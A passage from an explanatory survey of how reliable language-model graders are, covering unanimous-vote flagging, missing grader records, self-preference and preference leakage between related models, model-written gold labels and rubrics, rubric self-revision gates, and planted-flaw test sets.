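About 9.7% of the votes were missing at first, mostly because graders' replies didn't match the required format. The majority rule required eight pass votes, so a missing vote had the same effect as a fail. For example, a comment with seven passes, one fail and six missing votes failed. The majority rule's largest error was 14.8 points before the researchers recovered most of the missing votes and 4.8 points afterwards. The veto counted only actual fail votes, and missing votes made little difference to it.

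### Failing an answer only when every run agrees

MagicSchool's graders had the opposite problem and flagged far too much. A second model re-examined 140,000 failures from six months of grading and confirmed only 6% of them. Analysts had to read the flags to decide whether a product needed changing, so false ones took up much of their time.

The company has 21 graders, each of which looks for one kind of fault. For 16 of them, the same model now grades an output up to three, four or five times. The program stops as soon as one run passes the output, and the output goes to the main list only if every run fails it. If an output fails at least once and then passes, the program records it as a lower-priority "minority report".

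In theory, this rule can remove nearly all false flags. Suppose two in 1,000 outputs have a fault, and a grader catches 95% of faults but wrongly flags 5% of the other outputs. It raises about 50 false flags for every two real ones, so its precision, the share of its flags that are real, is about 4%. If three runs of the grader made mistakes independently, requiring all three to flag an output would raise precision to 93%.

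However, repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Rohlfs and colleagues ran each of three graders three times instead of once, with the same rubrics, and flags fell by only about 40% on average. In the invented example, a 40% drop in false flags would raise precision to no more than 6%.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from the rubrics. The old rubric for excessive praise could fail a response for containing three flattering phrases. The new one fails a response only if it contains at least five and the praise crowds out the teaching. The grader that checks reading level runs only once, yet its flag rate fell from 11.3% to zero after changes to its rubric and model.

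On 2,482 synthetic test cases, all the changes together reduced the number of flags from 4,002 to 88. Precision, the share of flags that identified real faults, rose from 0.6% (24 flags) to 48.9% (43 flags). People checked all of the new flags by hand but used fixed rules to dismiss some of the old ones. This difference hardly affects the comparison, because even if the rules had wrongly dismissed 40 real faults, the original precision would have been only 1.6%. A bigger concern is that the team used these same test cases to choose the rubrics, models and numbers of runs, so precision may be lower on new data.

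To check that the new graders still caught serious faults, the team assembled 570 responses with obvious ones, such as ignoring a student who mentions self-harm. The team prompted a model to produce the responses for most kinds of fault, and wrote the safety-critical ones by hand with some help from a model. The new graders caught all 570. But some graders had only 12 such cases, and a perfect score on 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. The team had also removed borderline cases and those on which people and model graders disagreed, so we can't tell from this result how many less obvious faults the graders miss. We can't tell from the larger set either, because nobody labelled the cases that no grader had flagged.

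Stopping at the first pass saves money but leaves gaps in the vote matrix. If a grader would fail an output in four runs out of five, there is a 20% chance that the first run passes it and the program records no disagreement. Nobody can then recount the votes under a majority rule, because most of the runs never happened. To find out what the unanimous rule misses, MagicSchool could complete all the runs for a random sample of outputs and have people label some of those with split votes.

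Rohlfs and colleagues say their rule would be wrong for a system that has to block harmful messages as they appear. MagicSchool has separate safeguards for that, and its graders work afterwards.

### Records that nobody kept

Even a full set of human decisions can't show how reliable a grader is if nobody saved the grader's output. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Four Ledgers, Not One Score*, found this problem when they audited a private system for testing graders on Japanese care notes. Software had created the notes from synthetic spoken reports and planted 69 errors in 47 of them by leaving out facts or inventing new ones. Reviewers then examined 22 of the notes, each with a list of its planted errors. They confirmed 22 of the planted errors, rejected 9 and added 79 errors that weren't listed.

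The system stored the planted errors under the name "judgeCards", as if a grader had found them. A standard scoring program would therefore have calculated a precision of 22 / (22 + 9) = 0.710 and a recall, the share of all errors that the grader found, of 22 / (22 + 79) = 0.218. The records contained no grader output for these notes, so both scores would have been the same whether a grader had found every error or none.

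The 0.710 figure is the share of reviewed planted errors that people accepted. The share for all 69 planted errors could be anywhere from 32% to 87%, depending on how many of the 38 unreviewed ones people would have accepted. Only three notes had two reviewers, which is too few to measure how well the reviewers agreed.

Chang and Zhu recommend keeping four separate records, which they call ledgers:

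| Ledger | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Planted errors | What the software changed in each note, and how |
| Grader output | What the grader reported, with its model, prompt and settings |
| Human decisions | Whether people confirmed or rejected each reported error |
| Human discoveries | Errors that people found for themselves |

The Japanese system lacked the second ledger. That ledger should also include the notes in which the grader found nothing, so that nobody mistakes an empty result for a run that never happened.

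With all four ledgers, a team can calculate a grader's precision and recall if the grader never saw the list of planted errors and people reviewed everything it reported. Recall also requires a thorough search for errors that the grader missed. When these conditions aren't met, Chang and Zhu would report that the figure can't be determined. The scoring program in their audit instead returned a perfect 1.0 whenever it had nothing to count.

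## Graders related to the models they grade

Saved votes can also show whether a juror favours models related to itself. CAREBench's votes gave no clear sign of this, but several other studies found that graders prefer their own answers, those of their model family, or those of models trained on their output. Such a preference is hard to measure because a good model's answers may deserve the high rank it gives them.

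### Preference leakage

Developers often train a small model, the student, on answers written by a large one, the teacher. If the teacher then grades the student, it is grading an imitation of itself. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, gave that name to the inflated scores that can result. They study three relations between the teacher and the grader:

- Same model: one model writes the training answers and grades the student.
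- Inheritance: one model descends from the other, through further training or through training on its output.
- Same family: the two are different versions or sizes of, say, GPT, and probably share much of their design and training data.

The main experiment tested the first relation:

1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions.
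2. The researchers trained Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B separately on each set of answers, which gave three students per model. They started from versions without instruction training, since that training might already have included another model's answers.
3. The students answered 500 hard questions from the benchmark Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0.
4. The teachers compared the answers of each pair of students and picked the winners.

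On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student. Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%, and its own student 63.2%. The two graders' average for GPT-4o's student is 45.95%, and GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% higher than that. Their average for Gemini's student is 54.05%, and Gemini's figure is 16.9% higher. The leakage score is the mean of these two increases, 18.4%. When the students are about equally good, the score is close to the number of percentage points a student gains when its own teacher grades it rather than the other teacher, which is 18.3 here.

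| Teachers, also the graders | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

Gemini alone can't explain the results, because when Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the pair of GPT-4o and Claude averaged 10% to 12%. But both pairs with high scores in the table include Gemini, and the table would look much the same if Gemini were the only biased grader. A comparison with human votes on 100 questions also found the strongest bias in Gemini.

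The other relations produced less leakage. These are averages over both benchmarks for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation between teacher and grader | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, the first students wrote training answers for new students, so the graders were two steps removed from the models they graded. The graders for the last row were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are older and weaker models. Noisier verdicts alone would lower the score, so the more distant relation may not explain the whole drop.

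Leakage also depended on the training method. It was 23.6% when students learned from the teacher's answers, 5.2% when the teacher only chose between pairs of answers, and −2.7% when the student just saw four of the teacher's answers in its prompt. Mixing in other training data lowered leakage gradually, with no threshold below which it disappeared. Smaller students generally had higher leakage than larger ones from the same family, and the highest was 50.7%, for Qwen 2.5 3B on Arena-Hard. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on programming and writing.

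Each grader did no better than about chance when asked which of two answers came from its own student. But a small classifier could tell the three teachers' students apart 82.4% of the time, so the students had picked up recognisable patterns. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

A high leakage score shows that two graders disagree in ways that favour models related to them, not that either is wrong. A teacher's answers and verdicts may reflect the same reasonable standard for, say, how much detail a reader needs. Li and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-4 on pairs of answers that people had judged, each including one from one of its students. GPT-4's errors were lopsided by 17.8 points. Adding a warning about bias to the prompt didn't reduce this figure (18.3), but adjusting the verdicts with a separate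 set of labelled examples reduced it to 7.3.

### Deserved and undeserved preference

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measure self-preference with a DBG score, which is the win rate a model gives its own answers minus the win rate that gold judges give them. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own answers a 52.3% win rate against those of Llama 3.1 70B, while the gold judges gave them 54.5%, so Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points. Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, so comparing only the two models' ratings would have suggested that Qwen slightly favored itself.

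The gold judges were three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their majority vote matched human judgments on 74 of 100 pairs. The three models could make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine graders did.

Small models had by far the highest DBG scores. Against Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen 2.5 14B scored 2.1. With 500 questions, the 14B model's score could differ from zero by chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models favour themselves less. However, a grader that picks at random can have a high DBG score. If its own answers should win 5% of the time and it picks them 50% of the time, it scores 45 points despite having no preference.

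*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) sorts individual verdicts into legitimate and illegitimate self-preference. Llama 3.1 8B compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's, and the majority vote of Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet served as the gold judgment. When Llama chose its own summary, the preference counted as legitimate if the gold judgment agreed and illegitimate if it did not.

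People then checked 283 of the gold judgments and agreed with 80.2% of them. They agreed with 84.7% where Llama's preference was labelled legitimate, but only 43.8% where it was labelled illegitimate, meaning biased. The study's main result is that a small change to Llama's internal activity reversed up to 97% of the "illegitimate" verdicts, but some of those verdicts were probably right to begin with. The versions that reached 97% also reversed between 47% and 93% of the legitimate ones, so they partly just made Llama less likely to choose its own summaries.

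Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, add a control for graders that are merely unsure. They take questions on which the grader's own answer should lose and measure how likely the grader is to pick it anyway. Then they replace that answer with another model's losing answer and measure again. Only the excess counts as self-preference. These results use the AlpacaEval data that Chen and colleagues had released:

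| Grader | Probability of picking its own losing answer | Excess over another model's losing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | +22.9 points |

The smallest Qwen model was close to guessing. Among the Qwen models, the excess grew with size, the opposite of the trend in the DBG scores. Models still supplied the gold judgments in this test, but another test used reading questions with an answer key. In that test, Llama 3.1 8B was 7.6 points less likely to pick its own wrong answers than another model's, and Qwen 2.5 7B was 6.5 points less likely.

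Across all their experiments, Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to uncertainty, and half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites the figure as roughly 90%. The figure deserves some caution because Roytburg and colleagues also use the same number in their abstract for the share of self-preference in the findings that stayed significant. In the table above, the control removes between 47% and all of the apparent bias.

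### The same answer under different graders

Another approach keeps the answer fixed and changes the grader. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did, and all eight favoured their own answers.

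GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, ranking its own answers 2.94 places higher than the other graders did. The published results imply that it ranked them at about 1.7 on average, while the others ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 had a bias of only 0.97 places, but this could hardly have been larger, because it ranked its own answers first nearly every time and the other graders also tended to rank them first. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers near the bottom, only 0.32 places higher than the others did.

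Removing the rubric left the average bias almost unchanged, at 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. Showing the models' names lowered it slightly, by 0.09 places. In simulated conversations with patients, the bias was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

Graders also favoured models from their own family, ranking their answers 1.27 places higher than graders from other families did. This average includes each model's ranking of its own answers, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of how much a model favours itself and how much it favours its sibling. Let x be the advantage a model gives its own answer and y the advantage it gives its sibling's, both measured against graders from other families. Then (x + y)/2 = 1.27. The main figure, 1.22, compares a model's ranking of its own answer with the average ranking from seven other models, one of them its sibling,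 so x − y/7 = 1.22. This gives x ≈ 1.4 and y ≈ 1.2, so barring a model from grading itself would leave most of the bias if its sibling could still grade it.

Ansari and colleagues have not finished their physician review, so nobody knows which rankings are most accurate. Still, the graders can't all be right when each ranks its own answers higher than the others do.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of older open models on 194 prompts. No grader judged its own answers, but each judged those of a relative. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with a Qwen grader and 54.4% with graders from the other three families, a difference of 7.6 points. Yi's answers won 49.7% with a Yi grader and 42.1% with the others, the same difference. Comparing how often a grader favored its own family with how often it favored the others would have been misleading.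 That method gives a gap of 16 points for Qwen and about zero for Yi, because Qwen's answers were better.

The average lift was 6.7 points. It persisted when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human preferences on a labeled subset, though their two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items. Familiarity may explain part of the lift. Each word or word fragment in a related model's answer was, on average, about twice as predictable to the grader as in other answers. Controlling for this predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, but that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

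### Juries without related graders

Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, propose keeping such preferences out of a model's score by dropping every juror from that model's vendor and averaging the other jurors' scores. With jurors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, an OpenAI model's score is the average of the Anthropic and Google jurors' scores, while a Meta model's score is the average of all three.

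In their experiments, the researchers let OpenAI graders score OpenAI models, then applied the rule afterwards to see what difference it made. No ranking changed, and no score moved by more than 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also compared how strongly GPT-4o-mini and the other jurors favoured GPT-4o-mini's answers over a rival's. GPT-4o-mini's preference was 0.04 higher than the other jurors' for clinical reasoning (95% interval 0 to 0.08) and 0.04 lower for both legal analysis and drug interactions.

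These effects are close to zero, but the test was small, with 40 questions per subject and one grader that was also a candidate. Two of the three candidates came from OpenAI, and if GPT-4o-mini favoured both equally, comparing them would not reveal the bias.

The rule can also introduce bias. Suppose the OpenAI juror scores every answer 0.09 higher than the other two jurors do. This raises the three-juror average by 0.03 for every model except OpenAI's, which that juror doesn't grade. An evaluator can avoid this by adjusting for each juror's strictness before averaging, or by using only jurors unrelated to any of the candidates.

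*AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether AI agents act safely, used a jury of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of four models from those vendors, the researchers replaced the related juror with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and regraded 250 samples. The share rated safe changed by at most 2.0 points, and all four confidence intervals included zero. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), which studies whether AI systems play down their makers' controversies, also checked whether its graders favoured their own companies, and found no significant partiality for any of seven companies. This result is little evidence about whether graders favour familiar writing, which is a different kind of partiality.

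### Why the studies disagree

The studies may disagree largely because they measure different things. Ansari and colleagues report the bias of single graders, while *AURA-Eval* reports its effect on a jury's result. If three jurors' scores are averaged, a preference of 0.04 in one juror moves the result by only 0.013, about the size of the largest shift in CoEval. In a majority vote, one juror's bias can change the result only when the other two disagree.

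Using a jury doesn't always make the problem negligible. Awuni and colleagues found that when one juror was from the same model family as one of the candidates, 18.5% of pairwise results differed from a balanced jury's. Some of that difference is probably ordinary disagreement between graders, since removing one family from the balanced jury changed 2.2% to 13.4% of results.

The task probably matters as well. A grader that must rank eight good medical answers without ties has to order some that are almost equal, so a slight preference for one style can decide their order. Style has less opportunity to affect a verdict on whether an agent acted safely. The low leakage on mathematics questions fits this explanation.

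Differences in rubrics and model generations explain less of the disagreement between studies. General criteria such as accuracy and completeness made almost no difference in Ansari and colleagues' study, and they cite earlier work in which self-preference persisted even with yes-or-no criteria. *AURA-Eval* and Ansari and colleagues both used 2026 models but reached opposite results, and Awuni and colleagues found the effect in models from 2024. Sample size is a more likely explanation, because with 40 questions per subject, CoEval could easily miss an effect that 620 would reveal.

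Leaving out related jurors is a sensible precaution when other good graders are available. When they aren't, an evaluator can replace the related juror on a sample, as in *AURA-Eval*, and see whether the results change. Neither step helps if the relation is hidden. Under CoEval's rule, GPT-4o could grade the Mistral student trained on its answers, because the two models come from different vendors. Developers often don't disclose their training data, so an evaluator may be unable to tell that a model was trained on its grader's answers.

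## Models that write the gold labels or the rubric

CoEval keeps models related to the candidate off the jury, but that rule doesn't restrict who writes the rubric and the gold labels. In closed-loop authorship, the grader or a closely related model writes them, so a mediocre grader can look perfect when compared with the gold set.

### How shared errors look like accuracy

Suppose one model writes the gold labels for a set of yes-or-no items, another model grades them, and each is right on 85% of the items. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of items. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on 100%, even though the grader is still right on only 85%.

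Between these extremes, agreement depends on φ, the correlation between the two models' errors:

agreement = 74.5% + 25.5% × φ.

Agreement equals the grader's true accuracy when φ is about 0.41 and overstates it when φ is higher. Kohli's nine graders had an average φ of 0.39 on one dataset, which would give 84% agreement. The most similar pair had a φ of 0.60, which would give 90%. Those two models came from different companies, so taking the labels from another company's model doesn't make them independent of the grader.

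Suppose a model writes the gold labels and gets 85% of them right. A perfect grader would match only 85% of those labels, while a copy of the model would match all of them, so a developer who chose graders by agreement would prefer the copy. More labels from the same model wouldn't help, and neither would the Rogan-Gladen correction. If the copy's true sensitivity and specificity are both 85%, it gives a raw score of 78% to a model with a true pass rate of 90%. Measured against the gold labels, however, its sensitivity and specificity are both 100%, so the correction leaves the score at 78%. Bloom uses Claude Opus 4.1 at every stage, which is why its 40 hand-scored transcripts are important.

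### Relevance labels for search engines

Researchers who evaluate search engines have debated model-written labels since at least 2023. Much of the debate concerns TREC, a series of shared tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each team's system receives the same topics and returns a ranked list of documents for each. The collections are too large to read in full, so the organisers pool the top-ranked documents from many systems, and human assessors judge whether each pooled document is relevant. Documents outside the pool have no label, so a newer system can return many that nobody has judged.

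*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel et al., 2025) makes the case for letting a model judge which documents are relevant. A model labels documents almost instantly and at much lower cost, so researchers can test more systems on larger collections. Microsoft already uses OpenAI's models to assess relevance for Bing. Umbrela, an open-source tool, uses a similar prompt and can add missing judgments to a pool.

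Umbrela's labels also rank systems much as human labels do. Dietz and colleagues compared the two sets of labels on the 60 best systems from a 2024 TREC task. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.84, which means they ordered about 8% of system pairs differently.

Ian Soboroff argues in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) that a model used to write the gold labels becomes "a ceiling on performance". A better search engine loses points when it finds a relevant document that the model labelled irrelevant. The best possible score goes to a system that reproduces all the model's labels, including the wrong ones.

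Human assessors make mistakes too, and they could also mark a system down for being better than they are. But a document is relevant if it helps a person who is looking for something, so a person's judgment is closer to the standard than a model's. For this reason, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) say in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* that their primary concern is that models are not people. The ceiling matters most for systems that are about as good as the labelling model or better. Most checks of model labels use older systems, so they can miss the problem.

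In the same paper, Faggioli and colleagues warn of circularity, where a search system uses the model that will later label its results. They reply that the labelling model might be too expensive to run as a search engine, or might have information that the search engine lacks. They also point out that the argument about expense fails if the search engine uses the model only to re-sort a few promising documents.

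At least one TREC team built a model evaluator into its system, as Clarke and Dietz discuss in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024). The system's NDCG score was 0.81 with Umbrela's labels but 0.63 with human ones. NDCG runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system ranks relevant documents nearer the top.

To see what would happen if every team did this, Dietz and colleagues re-sorted every system's results by Umbrela's labels. Human labels showed that this improved the results, so it is a good way to build a search engine. Then they scored the re-sorted results with the same Umbrela labels:

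| | Original systems | Re-sorted with Umbrela |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall correlation between Umbrela's ranking and the human ranking | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Pairs of systems in a different order | 8% | 18% |

Among the top 20 systems, the correlation fell to 0.44. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with Umbrela's labels, which suggests that they had almost no room for improvement, but they scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

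This is an extreme case, because the re-sorting used the exact labels that later produced the scores. A real team would have to run its own copy of the model, which might give slightly different labels. The correlation also dropped partly because applying the same re-sorting to all 60 systems made them more alike, and similar systems are harder to rank with any labels. The inflated scores are better evidence of circularity than the drop in correlation, since similarity between systems can't explain why one set of labels gives 0.95 and the other 0.70.

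Dietz and colleagues would accept model labels if researchers had recently checked them against people's judgments and could show that the labelling model had not influenced the systems under test. The second condition is as hard to verify as the absence of preference leakage, and for the same reason.

### A model that revises its own rubric

A model can also set the standard by writing the rubric. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model repeatedly reviews a rubric to improve it. In their main task, an AI agent inspects a simulated company's cloud systems and reports the security problems it finds. The researchers built 12 simulated companies, planted two problems in each, and prepared 108 reports, 36 correct and 72 flawed. Most flawed reports missed a planted problem, put it in the wrong place, exaggerated it, or invented a problem.

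A rubric here is a list of yes-or-no checks, and a report passes only if it meets all of them. Each extra check is therefore another chance to fail a correct report. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct reports, and these mistakes are independent, only about 60% of correct reports pass (0.95¹⁰), even though each check looks reasonable on its own.

A person wrote the first rubric, which had six checks for each company and passed 97.2% of correct reports. Claude models then revised it over four rounds without any labelled reports. Their instructions were to look for ambiguities, gaps and flaws that no check would catch. The share of correct reports that passed fell to 5.6% and 11.1% in two runs with Claude Opus 5.5, to 5.6% with Haiku 5.5, and to 63.9% with Sonnet 5.5.

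The models had mostly added checks for advice on fixing the problems, which the task did not require. The revised rubrics caught more omissions that the original author had not foreseen, but they were useless because they failed nine out of ten correct reports.

Self-review also failed to fix rubrics that started out too strict. Opus wrote a rubric that passed only 5.6% of correct reports. The researchers then had it write test reports with intended verdicts, grade them with the rubric, and revise the rubric wherever the grades differed from those verdicts. The grades matched the intended verdicts on 71 or 72 of the 72 tests in every round, yet the rubric still passed only 5.6% of the real correct reports. Opus had included advice on fixes in its own "good" reports, so its tests could not reveal that the rubric was too strict.

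Labels from outside the loop worked much better. The researchers gave Opus correct pass-or-fail labels for 36 reports, and a single revision raised the share of correct reports that passed to between 80.6% and 83.3%. Opus also added a general check for any other real weakness that a report had left out, which caught all 12 reports with an omission that the rubric's author could not have anticipated. When Opus then reviewed its rubrics again without labels, it deleted this check from nearly every one, in one case because it was "vague". The share of these omissions caught fell to 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in another.

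The researchers designed the companies, the reports and the hand-written checks, while Opus wrote its rubric only from the list of each company's systems and problems. The gap between 97% and 6% may therefore exist partly because only the researchers knew what a report was supposed to contain.

Two datasets with independent human labels showed smaller effects in the same direction. On RAGTruth, where people had marked unsupported claims in answers and summaries, a revision based on 48 labelled responses raised the share of faithful responses that passed from 42.9% to 71.4%. One round of self-review lowered it to 46.4%. On SummEdits, a set of conversation summaries, one round of self-review lowered the share of accurate summaries that passed from 78.4% to 54.9%.

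### Gates for rubric changes

Asgari and colleagues then tried four gates, which are rules for deciding which changes to accept:

- **Regression test:** accept a new rubric only if it does almost as well as the old one on 36 labelled reports from four of the companies.
- **Frozen checks:** protect every check that came from a person or from labelled examples, and block new checks that fail more than half of all reports.
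- **Credit and blame:** use labelled reports to block the deletion of any check that alone caught a flaw, and to block new checks that fail a correct report.
- **Both:** combine frozen checks with credit and blame.

Credit for catching a flawed report is split equally among the checks that fail it, and blame for failing a correct report is split the same way. Across 12 series of revisions, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had been the only check to fail at least one flawed report, and only two had ever failed a correct one. Self-review thus mostly removed useful checks and left or added harmful ones.

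The table shows the worst result for each gate. The first column of figures gives results starting from the hand-written rubric, and the second gives results starting from the rubric that Opus had revised with labels. The results without a gate cover all 12 companies, and the others cover eight.

| Gate | Correct reports passed | Unforeseen omissions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rubric | 95.8% | 100% |
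| None | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Regression test | 70.8% | 100% |
| Frozen checks | 83.3% | 100% |
| Credit and blame | 83.3% | 25% |
| Both | 91.7% | 100% |

The regression test let through one harmful revision because the revision changed no verdicts on the four companies with labels. Credit and blame failed to protect the general check for omissions because each company had only one report with an unforeseen omission. The researchers withheld the label of whichever report they were scoring, so when they scored that one, no other evidence remained for the gate to use in judging whether the check was useful. A check can have no credit because the labelled set contains no example of the flaw it is meant to catch.

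The combined gate kept nine of ten series within five points of their starting quality. In the tenth, Sonnet reworded the general check so much that the program treated it as a new check, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 75.0% to 58.3%.

The combined gate also used more information than the regression test, because its labels came from the same companies on which the researchers measured the results. On RAGTruth, where both gates used the same labelled responses, both kept the share of faithful responses that passed at 71.4%. On SummEdits, the combined gate recovered only about half of the loss. The simplest safe rule in the main task was to let models delete or merge checks but never add any, though even this rule lost about eight points on SummEdits.

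### Model labels that a person reviews

Many teams have a model write the gold labels and a person check some or all of them. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models could replace expensive graders during training. GPT-4o wrote all 25,008 labels in the main dataset, each recording whether a response met one criterion. People then reviewed 600 of these labels, covering 100 responses. Their agreement with GPT-4o, weighted by the importance of each criterion, was 90.9%. Most disagreements were about softer qualities such as completeness and clarity.

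One of the small graders, with 1.7 billion parameters, matched GPT-4o's labels 87.5% of the time on the same weighted measure. GPT-4o and people differed on 9.1% of decisions in the review. If the review is typical of the whole set, the small grader's agreement with people could be up to 9.1 points below or above 87.5%, which is a range of about 78% to 97%. The small grader learned from GPT-4o's labels, so it may well have copied some of GPT-4o's mistakes, which would put its agreement with people towards the lower end.

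Xie and colleagues call GPT-4o's labels an operational reference, not human truth. Comparing a small model's labels with them shows how well it imitates GPT-4o. To find out how well it grades, the researchers would need to compare its labels directly with people's, and could start with the 600 reviewed decisions.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) ran their main experiment with a program that marked an answer correct only if it matched a stored answer. To check the program, they had ChatGPT propose labels for 150 model responses to trivia questions, and one person reviewed every label. Of the 62 responses that the program had marked as errors, the review found that 40 were correct, 19 were wrong and three were unclear.

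ChatGPT was neither the original grader nor the model under test, so the process was only partly circular. The reviewer may still have accepted ChatGPT's labels too readily. Dietz and colleagues call this the "rubber-stamp effect" and cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first tended to agree with it, even when it was wrong. Terven and colleagues say that one person's review of ChatGPT's labels is not independent verification.

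Correcting the labels barely changed the main conclusion on one set of questions. A method for deciding which answers to show beat the simpler alternative by 0.0183 points under the original grading and by 0.0180 after the corrections. But the review covered only a small part of the data, so a mistake in the remaining labels could still affect the conclusion.

Dietz and colleagues suggest testing for rubber-stamping by mixing some deliberately wrong labels in with the model's proposals. If the reviewer approves 15 of 20 wrong labels, the review has added little. A team can also have someone label a sample without seeing the proposals and compare the two sets of labels.

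### Labels known because someone planted the flaw

The best defence of model-written test items is that some labels don't depend on anyone's judgment. If a researcher changes the name of the affected server in a correct report, the report becomes wrong. A model can make the change, as long as a program or a person confirms that it did. The label is then correct even if the grader shares every blind spot of the model that made the change.

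The design company Canva tests its search tool in a similar way, according to Dietz and colleagues. A model invents a document, other documents that are similar or dissimilar to it, and a query from a user trying to find the original document again, so the correct result is known from the start. Statistics about real users keep the invented documents and queries realistic, and nobody has to read private files. Canva later runs experiments with real users, which can show whether improvements on the invented test carry over.

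Planted flaws are particularly good at exposing weak graders. Terven and colleagues considered using a model to grade the trivia answers and tested it on 56 made-up difficult cases. It graded 44 correctly (79%), which was below their 90% requirement, so they didn't use it.

However, a grader that catches every planted flaw may still miss flaws that nobody thought to plant. In Asgari and colleagues' data, the hand-written rubric caught all 60 reports with planted flaws and none of the 12 with unforeseen omissions. If the gold set had included only planted flaws, the rubric's measured catch rate would have been 100%. Real outputs contain both flaws that people foresee and flaws that they don't, in proportions that nobody knows beforehand.

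The person who plants a flaw can also be wrong about whether it matters. In the Japanese care notes that Chang and Zhu audited, reviewers rejected some of the planted errors and found many others that weren't on the list. So an answer isn't necessarily good because no flaw was planted in it, or bad because one was.

Planted differences can also be unnaturally simple. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, discusses a benchmark whose creators used different prompts to have a model write answers at three levels of quality. When lawyers compared these answers in pairs, their rankings correlated at 0.91 with the intended order. But the prompts made each answer better or worse in every respect at once. Real answers tend to be good on some issues and weak on others, so the result may not apply to them.

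Gold sets made by planting flaws usually contain far more bad items than good ones, which can hide an overly strict grader. The rubric that passed only 5.6% of correct reports also caught 98.6% of flawed ones, so its accuracy would be 89% on a set where 90% of the reports are flawed. Gold sets with planted flaws should therefore include plenty of good items.

### Keeping the roles apart

The strongest evidence for writing gold labels without seeing the grader's verdicts comes from school exams, where a second examiner often re-marks work that another has already marked. *A review of literature on item-level marker agreement* (Curcin, 2010) cites several studies that found lower agreement when the second examiner could not see the first one's marks. For example, when examiners re-marked English papers blind, the two sets of marks had correlations of 0.73 to 0.93. In routine checks where the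 second examiner could see the original marks, correlations were generally above 0.95. These results come from different exams, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Carmen Vidal Rodeiro gives two possible reasons in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*. The first examiner's notes may help the second examiner find the best mark, or the second may simply shift their mark towards the one already on the page. Either way, the second mark is no longer independent evidence about the first, which is a problem in a gold set even though helpful notes are welcome in an ordinary exam.

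Senior examiners at exam boards agree on the correct marks for some scripts in advance, and the board mixes these scripts into each examiner's normal work with the marks hidden. Curcin reports that English regulations at the time required regular comparisons with a senior examiner's marks. An evaluator can do the same with a model grader by storing the gold labels before the first grading run.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a study that followed this order. Panthi and Abdelfattah had 1,902 disputed cases to settle. They first defined the categories and had people label 115 of the cases. Agreement among the five human raters was good, with a kappa of 0.83, and each of the five models had a kappa between 0.77 and 0.87 with the human labels. Only after this did the models vote on all 1,902 cases.

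Developers also have to keep the final test set out of prompt tuning. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a grader prompt on the same 40 items. If every version is really right 85% of the time, and they make mistakes independently, the best one will score about 93% on average. The developer would report a gain of eight points, but the chosen version would still average 85% on new items.

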